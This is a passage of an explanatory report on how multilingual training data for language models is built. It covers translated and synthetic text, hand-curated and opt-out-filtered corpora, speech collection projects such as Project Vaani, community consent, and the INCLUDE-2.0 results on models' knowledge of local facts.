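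TransWebLLM's biggest leads are in Swahili and Welsh, where Llama and Qwen did little better than chance. Guessing would score about 37 percent on the Swahili tests and 32 percent on the Welsh ones. TransWebLLM also beat two models that specialise in these languages, AfriTeVa, which scored 40.6 in Swahili, and the 3-billion-parameter BritLLM, which scored 37.1 in Welsh. Specialised models for Arabic and Indonesian scored slightly higher than TransWebLLM.

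Most of the tests are translations from English, and some resemble the training pages. In Indonesian, TransWebLLM beat Llama 3.2 by 11 points on the ARC science questions but was slightly behind on choosing story endings and on cause and effect. In Swahili, it was slightly behind on science but clearly ahead on the other tests, so training on school-like text doesn't explain all the results.

TransWebLLM averaged 25.7 percent on a translated version of MMLU, barely better than guessing, while Qwen2.5 scored 47.3. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format was probably part of the problem, because further training that included multiple-choice questions, code and ordinary web pages raised TransWebLLM's score to 32.3.

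### Which pages to translate

In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, DatologyAI tested whether it matters which English pages are translated. The company ran more of its two-language experiments, this time pairing English with Hindi, Bengali or Arabic. The English half of the training data was the same curated text every time, so the test measures what translations add for a model that already trains on high-quality English text.

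Adding translations of random English pages to the ordinary FineWeb2 text improved results only marginally. Translating pages that a quality classifier had scored highly raised results by a relative 5.1 percent over the baseline. The company's full pipeline, which includes translation and is adapted to each language, did considerably better than either method.

A much larger project does not rule out that page quality is the whole explanation. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 100 billion tokens of high-scoring English web pages into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The result contains 182 times as much Maltese text as HPLT's latest collection of web pages.

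Idahl and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on translated or native text and compared them in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. Models trained on translations needed 28 billion tokens to match the score that models trained on native text reached after 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens of translations, they scored about 15 percent higher. But the native text had been filtered less strictly, and Idahl and colleagues accept that better source pages could account for the entire gain. The comparison still reflects the choice many model builders face, because an equally strict filter would leave very little native text in a small language.

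### What stays English

Translation makes a text less Western only in its language. A Swahili translation of a school page about the US Senate still has an American origin, subject and assumptions, as does the Hindi version of the Super Bowl article.

TransWebEdu also shows that using less Western text doesn't necessarily reduce its share of a dataset. Its English source is less than one percent the size of FineWeb, so the method needs far less English text than the usual mixtures do. But every page in the dataset began as an English web page. Although some of those pages came from India, Nigeria or the Caribbean, replacing native Indonesian pages with these translations almost certainly makes the content more Western.

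Two Indonesian tests show the effect. In both, the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects, so guessing would score 50 percent. XCOPA is translated from English, while Indonesian writers wrote COPAL-ID from scratch about local life, in both standard Indonesian and everyday Jakarta speech.

| Model | XCOPA (translated) | COPAL-ID (locally written) |
|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 60.6 | 48.8 |
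| TransWebLLM after some ordinary web text | 65.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 61.4 | 52.5 |
| Gemma | 64.4 | 55.0 |
| Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model | 69.6 | 62.6 |

Every model did worse on the local test, but TransWebLLM, which was trained on about 150 billion tokens of Indonesian, dropped the most, to chance level.

The same weakness appears in Norwegian. Idahl and colleagues trained models on either native or translated Norwegian text. Throughout training, the native-text models were better at completing idioms and answering quizzes from the national broadcaster, but the translated-text models eventually moved ahead on Norwegian adaptations of two English common-sense and science tests. Norway is a Western country, so this gap comes from dependence on English in particular.

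Training on translated text can also make a model's wording less natural. TransWebLLM scored 65.1 percent on a French test of grammar and vocabulary, below all seven other models. Judging by the scores, each half of the test had only 119 questions, but the gap to the next-worst model is 7 points. Idahl and colleagues asked people to choose the more fluent of two continuations without knowing which model had written them. The model trained on native text won more often in five of six languages, although one of those five comparisons had only 20 votes. Ratings by a language model showed no such disadvantage for translated text, which is a reason to be careful with automatic ratings of fluency.

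The usual test scores don't reflect translator quality. Idahl and colleagues compared Swedish translations from a small translator and two much larger ones, which used 3.1 million chip-hours across all their languages. Models trained on the three translations scored almost identically on standard tests, but the judge of fluency preferred text from the models trained on the larger translators' output.

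### Combining translated and native text

Supporters of translation can reply that a model can learn different things from different texts. Photosynthesis works the same way in Indonesia as in Ohio, so translations could teach general knowledge while a smaller native corpus supplies local knowledge and natural wording.

Wang and colleagues' second stage of training supports this. They trained TransWebLLM on another 90 billion tokens, half of them ordinary web text divided equally among the ten languages. This included fewer than 5 billion tokens of ordinary Indonesian text, yet the model's COPAL-ID score rose by nearly 9 points. Its French score rose by almost 10 points, to 74.8. They did not run a comparison with 90 billion more tokens of translation alone. Still, it seems unlikely that a little more translated Indonesian would have produced the COPAL-ID gain, since the model was still at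 chance after the first 150 billion tokens.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested the combination of translated and native text more directly. They trained models of 124 to 774 million parameters on translated Indonesian or Tamil text, then on a limited amount of native text. These models predicted new native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they also beat a model trained on twice as much native text. Even poor translations were evidently useful for training, since the Tamil translator scored only 4.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 for the Indonesian one.

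The results for grammar were mixed. The largest Tamil model scored 72.8 percent with both kinds of text and 70.9 with native text alone. In Indonesian, the model trained on native text alone scored higher, 57.4 percent to 54.5, though it had more than four times as much native text. Velasco and Roque also found that detecting toxic language, which depends on cultural nuance, required more native text than their other tasks.

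None of these studies fully tests the proposed division. Velasco and Roque measured prediction, grammar and a few language tasks but not knowledge of local facts. The Norwegian models were trained on either native or translated text, not a mixture. A proper test would keep the native text fixed, vary the amount of translation, and measure both general and local knowledge. It would also need a native corpus that contains local knowledge, which is far from certain for languages whose web text comes mostly from Bible sites and Wikipedia.

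### Generating text from local sources

Language models can also write new text in the target language from local documents. Researchers at the Indian company Krutrim used this method, among others, to produce 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, list what the models worked from:

| Starting material | Tokens kept (billions) | Share |
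|---|---|---|
| English documents | 383 | 70% |
| Indian-language documents | 63 | 12% |
| An English synthetic dataset, translated | 55 | 10% |
| Descriptions of imaginary people | 37 | 7% |
| Maths and reasoning problems | 5 | 1% |
| Web searches on neglected Indian topics | 0.13 | 0.02% |

Some of the English documents are about India because the researchers trained a classifier to find such pages, but most of this Indian-language text began as English. The method aimed most directly at local content took topics from Wikipedia's India category that the rest of the dataset had missed, and it produced the least text.

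In all eight languages tested, the quality checks also rejected less of the generated text when the source document was in the target language. In Punjabi, for example, the rejection rate fell from 8 to 5 percent.

To compare the dataset with web text, Manoj and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 billion tokens, 30 percent of them in Indian languages. On MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages, the model scored 28.2 percent with generated text and 28.3 percent with web text, both close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. With generated text, it was slightly better at judging sentiment but nearly 5 points worse at recognising paraphrases. Generated text can therefore replace web text in a small model, but there is no sign that the model learned more about India from it.

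*UPDESH* (2025) draws more on local sources. It used models with at least 235 billion parameters to write 9.5 million instruction examples in 13 Indian languages and English, based on each language's own Wikipedia. Models trained on the examples improved on tests of understanding and writing. However, the examples are post-training data, and most Indian-language Wikipedias are too small to supply the facts for hundreds of billions of pretraining tokens.

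Both projects' data also reflects whatever the generating models learned from the web. Their results can't refute the strong version of the critics' argument, which excludes text written by another model. TransWebLLM's results can't either, because a model translated nine-tenths of its training data.

### Translating into English

In 2026, Penedo and colleagues translated in the opposite direction to build FineTranslations, an open dataset of over a trillion tokens. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), they used Google's Gemma 3 27B to translate FineWeb2 pages from more than 500 languages into English. They took at most 50 billion tokens per language and left out languages whose pages came mainly from Bible sites and Wikipedia.

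The dataset is mainly meant for training better translation models from English into smaller languages. Its English half could also make the subjects covered in an English training set less Western, much as translated captions helped image models recognise landmarks around the world. Hugging Face reports that the translations keep much of the original cultural content and that models trained on them perform about as well as models trained on FineWeb.

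Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, found a clearer disadvantage. Kunz trained models with 125 million parameters on FineTranslations text from 24 languages and compared them with models trained on native English. With a gigabyte of training text each, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 on English web pages, while the best model trained on translations, from Swedish, had 21.0. Part of that gap exists because the native model's training text came from the same dataset as the test. On news articles, which avoid this problem, the perplexities were closer, at 11.8 for the native model and 13.3 for the translated-text model.

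The translations also had a less varied vocabulary, with between 351,000 and 611,000 different words, compared with about 836,000 in a native English sample of the same size. English is the easiest language for most systems to translate into, so translations into Swahili or Welsh probably lose more variety.

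## BLOOM, Apertus and Project Vaani: choosing or collecting the text

Filtering and translation both start from pages that a crawler has already copied. A few groups have instead chosen sources by hand, honoured website owners' refusals, or asked people to write and speak.

### BLOOM's hand-picked sources

BigScience, a year-long research workshop that began in May 2021, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The model's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports that more than 1,200 people registered for the workshop.

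BLOOM's developers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they then broadened the list from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and from Hindi and Urdu to other languages of India and its neighbours. Any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. The final list had 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

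*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants found the text. At hackathons run with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, they catalogued 252 sources. They also proposed 456 websites, mainly so that the English, Spanish, French and Chinese text would come from more countries. Fluent speakers set the filters for web pages in their own language.

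The resulting corpus, ROOTS, has 1.6 terabytes of text. The chosen sources supplied 62 percent, and the other 38 percent came from OSCAR, a ready-made dataset drawn from a single Common Crawl release. BigScience gave two reasons for adding OSCAR. Earlier models had relied heavily on Common Crawl, so leaving it out might have made comparisons with them invalid. The team also cited Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws and wrote that "we were missing about one third of data" for its compute budget.

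This is unusually direct evidence for Held and colleagues' argument. The builders wanted people to choose the text, but they judged from the scaling laws that this gave them too little, so they filled the gap from the web crawl.

Later research suggests that BigScience may not have needed the crawl. ROOTS has about 341 billion tokens, so the chosen sources supplied roughly 210 billion. A second pass over a text is worth about 97 percent as much as new text, according to Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 formula, so BigScience could have replaced the crawl by repeating about three-fifths of the text it had chosen. This estimate may be too optimistic for BLOOM, because models with many parameters per unique token overfit more easily. The team did repeat 25 billion tokens after Hoffmann and colleagues published their results partway through training. Even so, BLOOM trained on only about two tokens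 per parameter, a tenth of the recommended 20.

The 62 percent also includes web text, because BigScience took the pages of its chosen websites from Common Crawl's archive. It started with 614 sites, found usable pages for 539, and kept 147 after cleaning the text and dropping the smallest. Computer code is also part of the 62 percent and makes up 11 percent of ROOTS, so human language from chosen sources accounts for only about half the corpus.

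Choosing the text by hand lowered the English share to 30 percent, compared with 40 to 45 percent of Common Crawl's pages. Simplified Chinese accounts for 16 percent, French 13 and Spanish 11. English and the other Western European languages still make up about two-thirds of the human-language text, although some of this text comes from Latin America and elsewhere.

Choosing sources yielded little text in the African languages, which make up 22 of the 46 languages but only 0.03 percent of the text. People who knew these languages searched for text and found about 0.4 gigabytes. All of it came from chosen sources, because BigScience used OSCAR only for 13 other languages.

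On English tests, BLOOM roughly matched the original GPT-3 and trailed newer models, including OPT, Meta's English model of about the same size. It beat OPT at summarising text in several languages. Its translations from Swahili into English scored 37.4 on a version of BLEU, while M2M-100, a smaller model built for translation, scored 30.4. Both scored about 4 on translations from Yoruba. *BLOOM* reports fewer than 50,000 training tokens each for Swahili and Yoruba, but this must be a mistake, since its own table lists 236 megabytes of Swahili, or tens of millions of words.

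### Apertus and the right to opt out

The Swiss team behind Apertus, released in 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, took its text from the crawl but changed the rules for using it. *Apertus* describes the pretraining corpus as "compiled solely from web data". The team trained the models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the tokens in languages other than English.

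| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 2 | 214 |
| Human languages | 46 | 1,811 |
| English share | 30% | about 56% |
| English and other Western European languages, as a share of human-language text | 67% | roughly 73% |
| Text from a general web crawl | 38%, plus pages from chosen sites | nearly all |

The Apertus language shares are estimates based on the first training stage and FineWeb2's document counts. Apertus covers 40 times as many languages as BLOOM, but this did not make the mix less Western, because the team kept FineWeb2's languages in roughly their natural proportions.

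The consent rule relies on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the crawlers that may not copy its pages. Most builders who follow the file use the version from the day of the crawl. The Apertus team looked up the January 2025 version for the largest English and non-English sites, up to a million of each. If that version blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the site's pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the non-English tokens. The deletions probably did little harm to the models, since research cited by Common Crawl found that honouring such opt-outs caused almost no loss of general knowledge.

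If a site had no such file, the team treated its text as available, so a Swahili blogger who had never heard of AI crawlers was counted as willing. The lower loss of text outside English may mean that fewer site owners there object, or that fewer know how to.

Licence rules hurt performance more. For post-training, the team excluded datasets that ban commercial use or require users to share their own work on the same terms. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter model, removing such data cut the score on one version of the MMLU exam from 51 to 25 percent. On a multilingual version, the score fell only from 53 to 50, so part of the larger drop may reflect trouble with the answer format rather than lost knowledge.

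Meta's Llama 3.1 models make a useful comparison because they have the same sizes and also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, with only 8 percent multilingual text. These are the Apertus team's own results before post-training:

| Model | Language understanding, average | MMLU | Global-MMLU (multilingual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 | 52.1 |
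| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 | 77.0 |

At 8 billion parameters, Apertus scored two points lower in English and three points higher across languages, roughly as expected from its language mix. At 70 billion, it was far behind in both. The larger share of non-English text is unlikely to be the reason, because the smaller model had a similar mix. Among models with public training data, Apertus 70B scored highest on INCLUDE, but OLMo 2 32B, a mainly English model, scored higher than it on three other tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

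A builder can therefore publish all its data, respect opt-outs and still produce a useful multilingual model. But Apertus depends on crawled web text even more than BLOOM did.

### Books and PDFs

Libraries and archives hold text that crawlers can't easily reach. BigScience extracted articles from PDF files in a French scientific archive. The Apertus team had a cleaned set of scanned public-domain books with 28.7 billion tokens, more than all the Hindi in FineWeb2. It used about 20 billion of them, a little over 0.1% of all the training text, in a final training stage that taught the models to handle long documents.

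Books are harder to use for the languages that most need them. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), a paper by members of Masakhane, points out that much existing material in African languages is in closed journals or has never been digitized. Someone would have to find it, scan it and correct the errors. Using only out-of-copyright books probably leaves even less text for languages in which publishing grew mainly in recent decades.

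### Text from volunteers

Volunteers can write new text, but far too little for pretraining. For Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere's research lab, native speakers wrote or corrected 204,000 pairs of prompts and responses in 65 languages. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that 2,997 people from 110 countries took part over a year, or about 68 pairs each. At a generous 200 words a pair, the dataset would have about 41 million words.

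The Aya Collection has 513 million pairs, about 2,500 for every pair in the human-written dataset. According to *Aya Dataset* (2024), most of them come from existing datasets that contributors converted with templates or that the project translated into 101 languages, so the collection's size does not show that volunteers solved the problem of volume.

Aya's pairs are for post-training, where a small amount of text can change how a model answers. The Apertus team used about 4.2 million examples at that stage, including 46,000 in Romansh, a Swiss language with around 60,000 speakers. The team built the Romansh examples largely from dictionaries and translated sentences. Developers could collect a similar number for many other languages.

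Masakhane began in 2019 at a machine-learning conference in Africa. Its aims included building both datasets and a community of African researchers (*Masakhane*, 2020). Paying strangers online to label text, the usual method for English, wasn't feasible. Few local researchers were available to run such a project. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the field's five main conferences were African.

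Its members instead recruited speakers as researchers. They built translation tests from English into 39 African languages, then a dataset for recognising names of people and places, which grew from 10 languages to 21. Speakers also avoided text that an automatic filter would probably have kept. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports that they avoided BBC pages in Yoruba because of non-standard spelling, and BBC and Voice of America pages in Kinyarwanda because the dialects were mixed.

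These datasets help most with testing and specific tasks such as translation. They reduce the dependence on translated English benchmarks that Held and colleagues criticised, but they add almost nothing to the supply of pretraining text.

### Project Vaani's recordings

All these methods are limited by the fact that many people write little or nothing in their own language. Recording speech avoids this limit. Project Vaani, run by Indian researchers with Google, aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across India. Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *VAANI* that the project has recorded 31,255 hours so far, from 158,441 people in 165 of the country's roughly 800 districts. The recordings cover 105 languages, but most of the hours are in a few large ones.

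Local coordinators show each speaker photographs, many of them newly taken in that district, and ask them to say whatever comes to mind in the language they speak at home. Each speaker may contribute at most 15 minutes. Photographs work for people who can't read and for languages without a settled script. They also prompt speakers to use local names for local things, which web text often lacks. But 10 to 20 seconds of speech about a picture contains little history, science or argument.

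At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, an hour of speech has about 9,000 words. The full 150,000 hours would then contain

150,000 × 9,000 = 1.35 billion words

If all of it were Hindi, it would come to 3 billion tokens, at about 2.2 tokens a word. A 15-trillion-token training run uses 5,000 times as much. By the 20-to-1 rule, 3 billion tokens are enough for a language model of 150 million parameters. To reach the 160 billion tokens needed for an 8-billion-parameter model, the project would need about 8 million hours of recordings. At Vaani's average of 12 minutes a person, it would have to record some 40 million people.

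Most of Project Vaani's recordings have not been transcribed yet. Transcribers have written out 2,043 hours, or about 18 million words. A typical district has between 90,000 and 180,000 transcribed words, the length of one or two novels.

The same amounts are large for speech technology. Pulikodan and colleagues adapted three existing speech recognisers with transcripts in six languages. The unadapted models often produced the wrong script or repeated nonsense. Training on Vaani improved them substantially, even for Chakma and Bhojpuri, which had 32 and 24 hours of transcripts. The only available test for those two languages came from Vaani, so the models may do less well on other kinds of speech. In a separate experiment, Hindi recognisers trained on recordings from one state worked better in nearby states than in distant ones, which supports collecting by district as well as by language.

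The untranscribed recordings are useful too. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) describes a speech model trained on 29,912 hours of Vaani audio without transcripts. By contrast, *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) tests Hindi speech recognition with less than 11 hours of audio from 1,062 speakers.

African Next Voices, a similar project with Gates Foundation funding, aims for tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to twenty languages, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025). Its release for Bambara, a language of Mali, has 612 hours of raw recordings and about 423 after processing. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) calls it the largest open collection of Bambara speech for this purpose.

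| Material | Hours | Approximate words | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaani's Hindi benchmark | 11 | 98,000 | testing a speech recogniser |
| African Next Voices, Bambara | 423 | 3.8 million | training a basic recogniser |
| Vaani, transcribed part | 2,043 | 18 million | adapting recognisers to several languages |
| Vaani, all recordings so far | 31,255 | 280 million | pretraining a speech model on sound |
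| Vaani's goal | 150,000 | 1.35 billion | a language model of about 150 million parameters |
| Amount needed for a Hindi model with 8 billion parameters | 8.1 million | 73 billion | |

Recordings could still lead to much more text if they were used to train a speech recogniser good enough to transcribe radio archives. Ninety talk stations broadcasting continuously for ten years would produce nearly 8 million hours. The words would be the speakers' own, although the software would add errors. Few small languages have ninety stations, and the broadcasters would have to agree, but this is one of the few plausible ways to get billions of words that nobody has put on the web.

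A smaller amount of local text can also help a model more than expected from its token count. TransWebLLM, for example, improved with fewer than 5 billion tokens of ordinary Indonesian. Vaani aims to collect a number of words of a similar order, but spread over more than a hundred languages.

### Promises and deliveries

Governments, companies and foundations have recently promised far more than anyone has collected. Cheney (2025) reported in February that donors including the Gates Foundation had committed $10 million to bringing African languages into AI models. Microsoft, Google's charitable arm, the Gates Foundation and Masakhane's language hub have since chosen the winners of Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, a joint call for African language projects.

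The largest promise came on September 21, 2026, when the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners. They include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Associated Press' *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026). The Gates Foundation's joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal of enabling 3.4 billion people to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The partners plan to build open datasets, measure progress, turn the data into working tools and protect privacy and consent. The statement sets no target for hours of speech or words of text and does not divide the work among the partners. The partners could reach much of the goal with translation and speech recognition, without changing the models' main training text.

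The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), one of the 60, had already argued in July 2026 that this would fall short. Its report on a "minimum viable dataset" examines what a language needs to take part in AI. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* lists "Translation is not representation" among the findings, meaning that a system can translate a language without knowing its speakers' culture. TransWebLLM's poor results on locally written Indonesian questions support this. CODI offers communities a way to assess what data they have and plan what to collect, but the practical toolkit is still to come.

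Common Crawl launched its Web Languages Project in December 2024 to change the crawl itself by having speakers submit addresses of websites in their languages. BigScience kept only 147 of its 614 sites, which suggests that many of the submitted sites will yield little. The project also can't help where speakers have written little online.

| Project | Commitment | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|
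| Project Vaani | over 150,000 hours | 31,255 hours, 2,043 of them transcribed |
| African Next Voices | tens of thousands of hours in up to 20 languages | several releases, including 423 hours of Bambara |
| Gates Foundation coalition | AI in their own language for 3.4 billion people by 2031 | a joint statement |
| CODI | a toolkit for communities | a framework |
| Web Languages Project | wider language coverage in Common Crawl | over 4,700 suggested addresses |

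### Communities that refuse

More money for collection doesn't address Held and colleagues' point that some communities don't want outsiders to collect data in their language. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaii, warns that digitising Indigenous material without community control can become a new form of colonialism, in which companies train models on the material and return nothing. Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, likewise argues in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) that Indigenous communities must govern their own digital data. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) adds the practical point that a community may refuse later projects after one damages its trust.

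People who are happy to contribute can also lose out. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of Masakhane, whose volunteers made datasets that companies can use to improve their own products without supporting the volunteers or their communities. The companies with the most computing power then gain the most from public data.

Collectors have responded by offering several kinds of terms. Vaani requires consent forms, replaces names with anonymous codes, and publishes its data under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, use it if they give credit. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) promises contributors that they can withdraw consent completely. On the Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, contributors choose the licence and permitted uses for their datasets. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) lists frameworks that go further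 and leave ownership with the community, including the Māori principle of Kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License.

Some of these promises conflict. The African Languages Lab offers both full withdrawal and open-source distribution, but it can't recall copies others have downloaded or remove a recording's influence from models already trained on it. The Gates Foundation's coalition likewise wants both open licences and data sovereignty, but a community with control over its data may decide against an open licence. Individual consent forms also don't show whether the speaker's community agrees.

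*Vavanagi* (2026), a paper about a platform that Hula speakers run in Papua New Guinea, cites evidence from the Pacific that community-led projects can collect larger and better datasets than visiting linguists.

However, a community that refuses to join a recording project may still find its language in an AI model that learned it mainly from a translated Bible. Many of FineWeb2's smallest datasets come mostly from Bible sites, and the Apertus team trained on all 1,811 languages after checking for objections from website owners, who may not speak the languages on their sites.

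## INCLUDE-2.0: what models know about places outside the West

The last step of the 2023 argument is that training on Western text produces Western models. If so, models should know less about places that few web pages describe, and their answers should lean towards Western values even in other languages. Researchers can check these two predictions separately, but tests translated from English are little use for either.

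### Exam questions from 86 countries

*INCLUDE-2.0* tests models' knowledge of places with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Native speakers collected the questions from school and university exams, professional qualifications and licence exams, such as driving tests. The languages include 32 from Africa and 14 from India. About 78 percent of the questions had not appeared in a public benchmark before, though some of the original exams may still be on the web.

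GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, translated every question into English and sorted the questions into four types:

| Type | Name in the paper | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No regional content | region-agnostic | physical laws, anatomy |
| Rules that vary by place | region-conditional | speed limits, voting ages |
| Widely documented regional facts | region-anchored | major historical events, famous people |
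| Local facts | region-embedded | folk practices, traditional instruments, local historical figures |

Distinguishing the last two types requires judging whether major English-language reference works would contain the fact. In a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.5's labels matched a human annotator's about 80 percent of the time. The two human annotators agreed with each other 76 percent of the time.

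### Documented facts and local ones

These are the percentages of correct answers when the questions were in their original languages, averaged across languages. Guessing would score 25.

| Model | No regional content | Documented facts | Local facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
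| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 65.2 | 68.5 | 46.9 | 59.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 64.3 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 60.1 | 61.6 | 38.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.7 | 65.4 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 41.4 | 45.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 39.7 | 43.6 | 32.5 | 38.0 |

The first four are commercial models, which the paper classes as frontier systems. They scored 14.5 points lower on local facts than on documented ones. The open models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored an average of 14.4 points lower.

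Those averages look alike only because several open models are very weak. A model that scores 36 percent on documented facts can't drop much before it reaches the level of guessing. The eight open models with overall scores above 50 percent dropped by an average of 21.6 points, so the commercial models do have an advantage on local facts.

The drop fits the first prediction, but it partly follows from the labelling, which counts a fact as local if English sources rarely contain it. Local questions may also be harder for people. Nor does the drop measure a gap between the West and everywhere else, because a folk custom in Finland counts as local too. INCLUDE-2.0 warns against comparing countries or languages directly, because their exams differ.

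The English translations provide a better test, because models that learned about the world mainly through English should do better when the question is in English. On questions with regional content, 18 of 20 open-model configurations scored higher in English, by up to 11 points. All four commercial models scored higher in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points.

Translation errors could explain some of that advantage. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the benchmark, and a grammar question may make no sense once translated into English. Three of the commercial models also did better in the original language on questions with no regional content. Subtracting each model's difference between the two languages on those questions still leaves an advantage of about four to five points. The strongest models therefore seem to have learned some regional facts from text in the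 local language rather than from English pages.

INCLUDE-2.0 calls a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models together did no better than chance on it in both languages. Of the questions about documented and local facts, 13.6 percent were knowledge-dark overall, compared with 34 percent of those from Ghana and 30 percent of those from Nigeria. Both countries contributed thousands of questions, many in languages with very little web text, such as Dagbani.

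But some of the unanswered questions may be faulty. Gemini scored 92 percent on the Gujarati questions but only 32 percent on the Galician ones, although Galician is closely related to Portuguese. Errors in the answer key seem a more likely explanation for the Galician result than a lack of knowledge, and other sets could have the same problem. In Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia, no model scored above 27 percent. GPT-5.5 also had to translate the Ghanaian and Nigerian questions from languages it may handle poorly.

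### What larger models gain

Gemma 3's score on documented facts rose from 50.5 percent at 4 billion parameters to 68.5 percent at 27 billion, while its score on local facts rose from 36.1 to 46.9 percent. The gap grew from 14.4 to 21.6 points. The larger model made 36 percent fewer errors on documented facts but only 17 percent fewer on local ones. However, the local score's margin above guessing doubled, from 11 to 22 points, while the documented score's margin grew by a factor of 1.7. Local knowledge therefore fell further behind on the first two measures but not on the third.

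Developers often train larger models on more text, so the Gemma scores can't separate the effect of model size from that of training data. The Qwen3 models allow a better comparison because they were all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised the local score by 4.3 points and the documented score by 1.1. A larger model can apparently retain more local facts from the same amount of text, although Alibaba may also have post-trained the two models differently.

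The paper analyzes the effect of scale only on the gap between English and the original language. In a regression on open models from six families, this gap didn't reliably narrow in larger models. The estimate of how much size narrows the gap was 0.08, with a 95 percent interval from −0.21 to 0.45, which is too wide to rule narrowing out. Between the smallest and largest models in the main results, the gap fell from 9.2 to 4.0 points for Gemma 3 and from 16.3 to 10.1 for Llama 3.1, but stayed at 9.2 for Apertus.

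### Apertus against Qwen and Llama

Apertus-70B scored 38.5 percent overall, 20 points below Qwen 3-32B, despite having more than twice as many parameters. This gap alone does not show that respecting website owners' opt-outs, or using so much non-English text, produced a worse model.

Apertus trailed Qwen3 by 23 points on questions with no regional content, about twice the gap on questions about local facts, so its main weakness isn't knowledge of places. It also trailed by 18 points when the questions were in English. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than twice as many tokens as Apertus was trained on, from sources it hasn't disclosed, and post-trained it differently.

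The answer format may also have affected scores. The researchers asked each model to put a single letter between two tags, accepted several other formats, and gave zero to answers in any other form. Apertus may have had trouble with this, as it perhaps did on one version of MMLU. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored only half a point higher than its 8-billion-parameter version in *INCLUDE-2.0*, which suggests that something other than size limited its score.

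Llama 3.1-70B, a closer match to Apertus in size and amount of training text, scored 13 points higher on local facts despite its much smaller multilingual share. A larger non-English share evidently doesn't guarantee more local knowledge. But this comparison isn't controlled either, because the two models differ in their sources, filters and post-training. To measure the effect of data choice, researchers would need to retrain the same model with only the data changed.

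### Whether scale closes the gaps in English

Held and colleagues came closer to this in their 2025 comparison of national varieties of English, because they trained all the models themselves. Their relative scaling law compares the error on one kind of text with the error on a baseline, here American English:

G(F) = γF^Δβ

G is the ratio of the two errors, F is compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ determines how the ratio changes with compute. A negative Δβ means the gap narrows. With a Δβ of 0.0035, the ratio grows by about 0.8 percent for each tenfold increase in compute.

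The test texts came from the written part of the International Corpus of English. The full corpus has about a million words for each national variety, from people with at least a secondary education. Across the three training datasets, each tenfold increase in compute narrowed the Canadian gap by 0.3 to 0.5 percent, while the Nigerian gap widened by 0.3 to 0.8 percent and the Sri Lankan one by 0.5 to 0.9 percent.

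These changes are slow. Alibaba used roughly 17,000 times as much compute for Qwen3 8B as the researchers used for their largest runs. If the trend continued that far, the Nigerian gap would still widen, though by only another 1 to 3 percent, so compute alone won't remove it.

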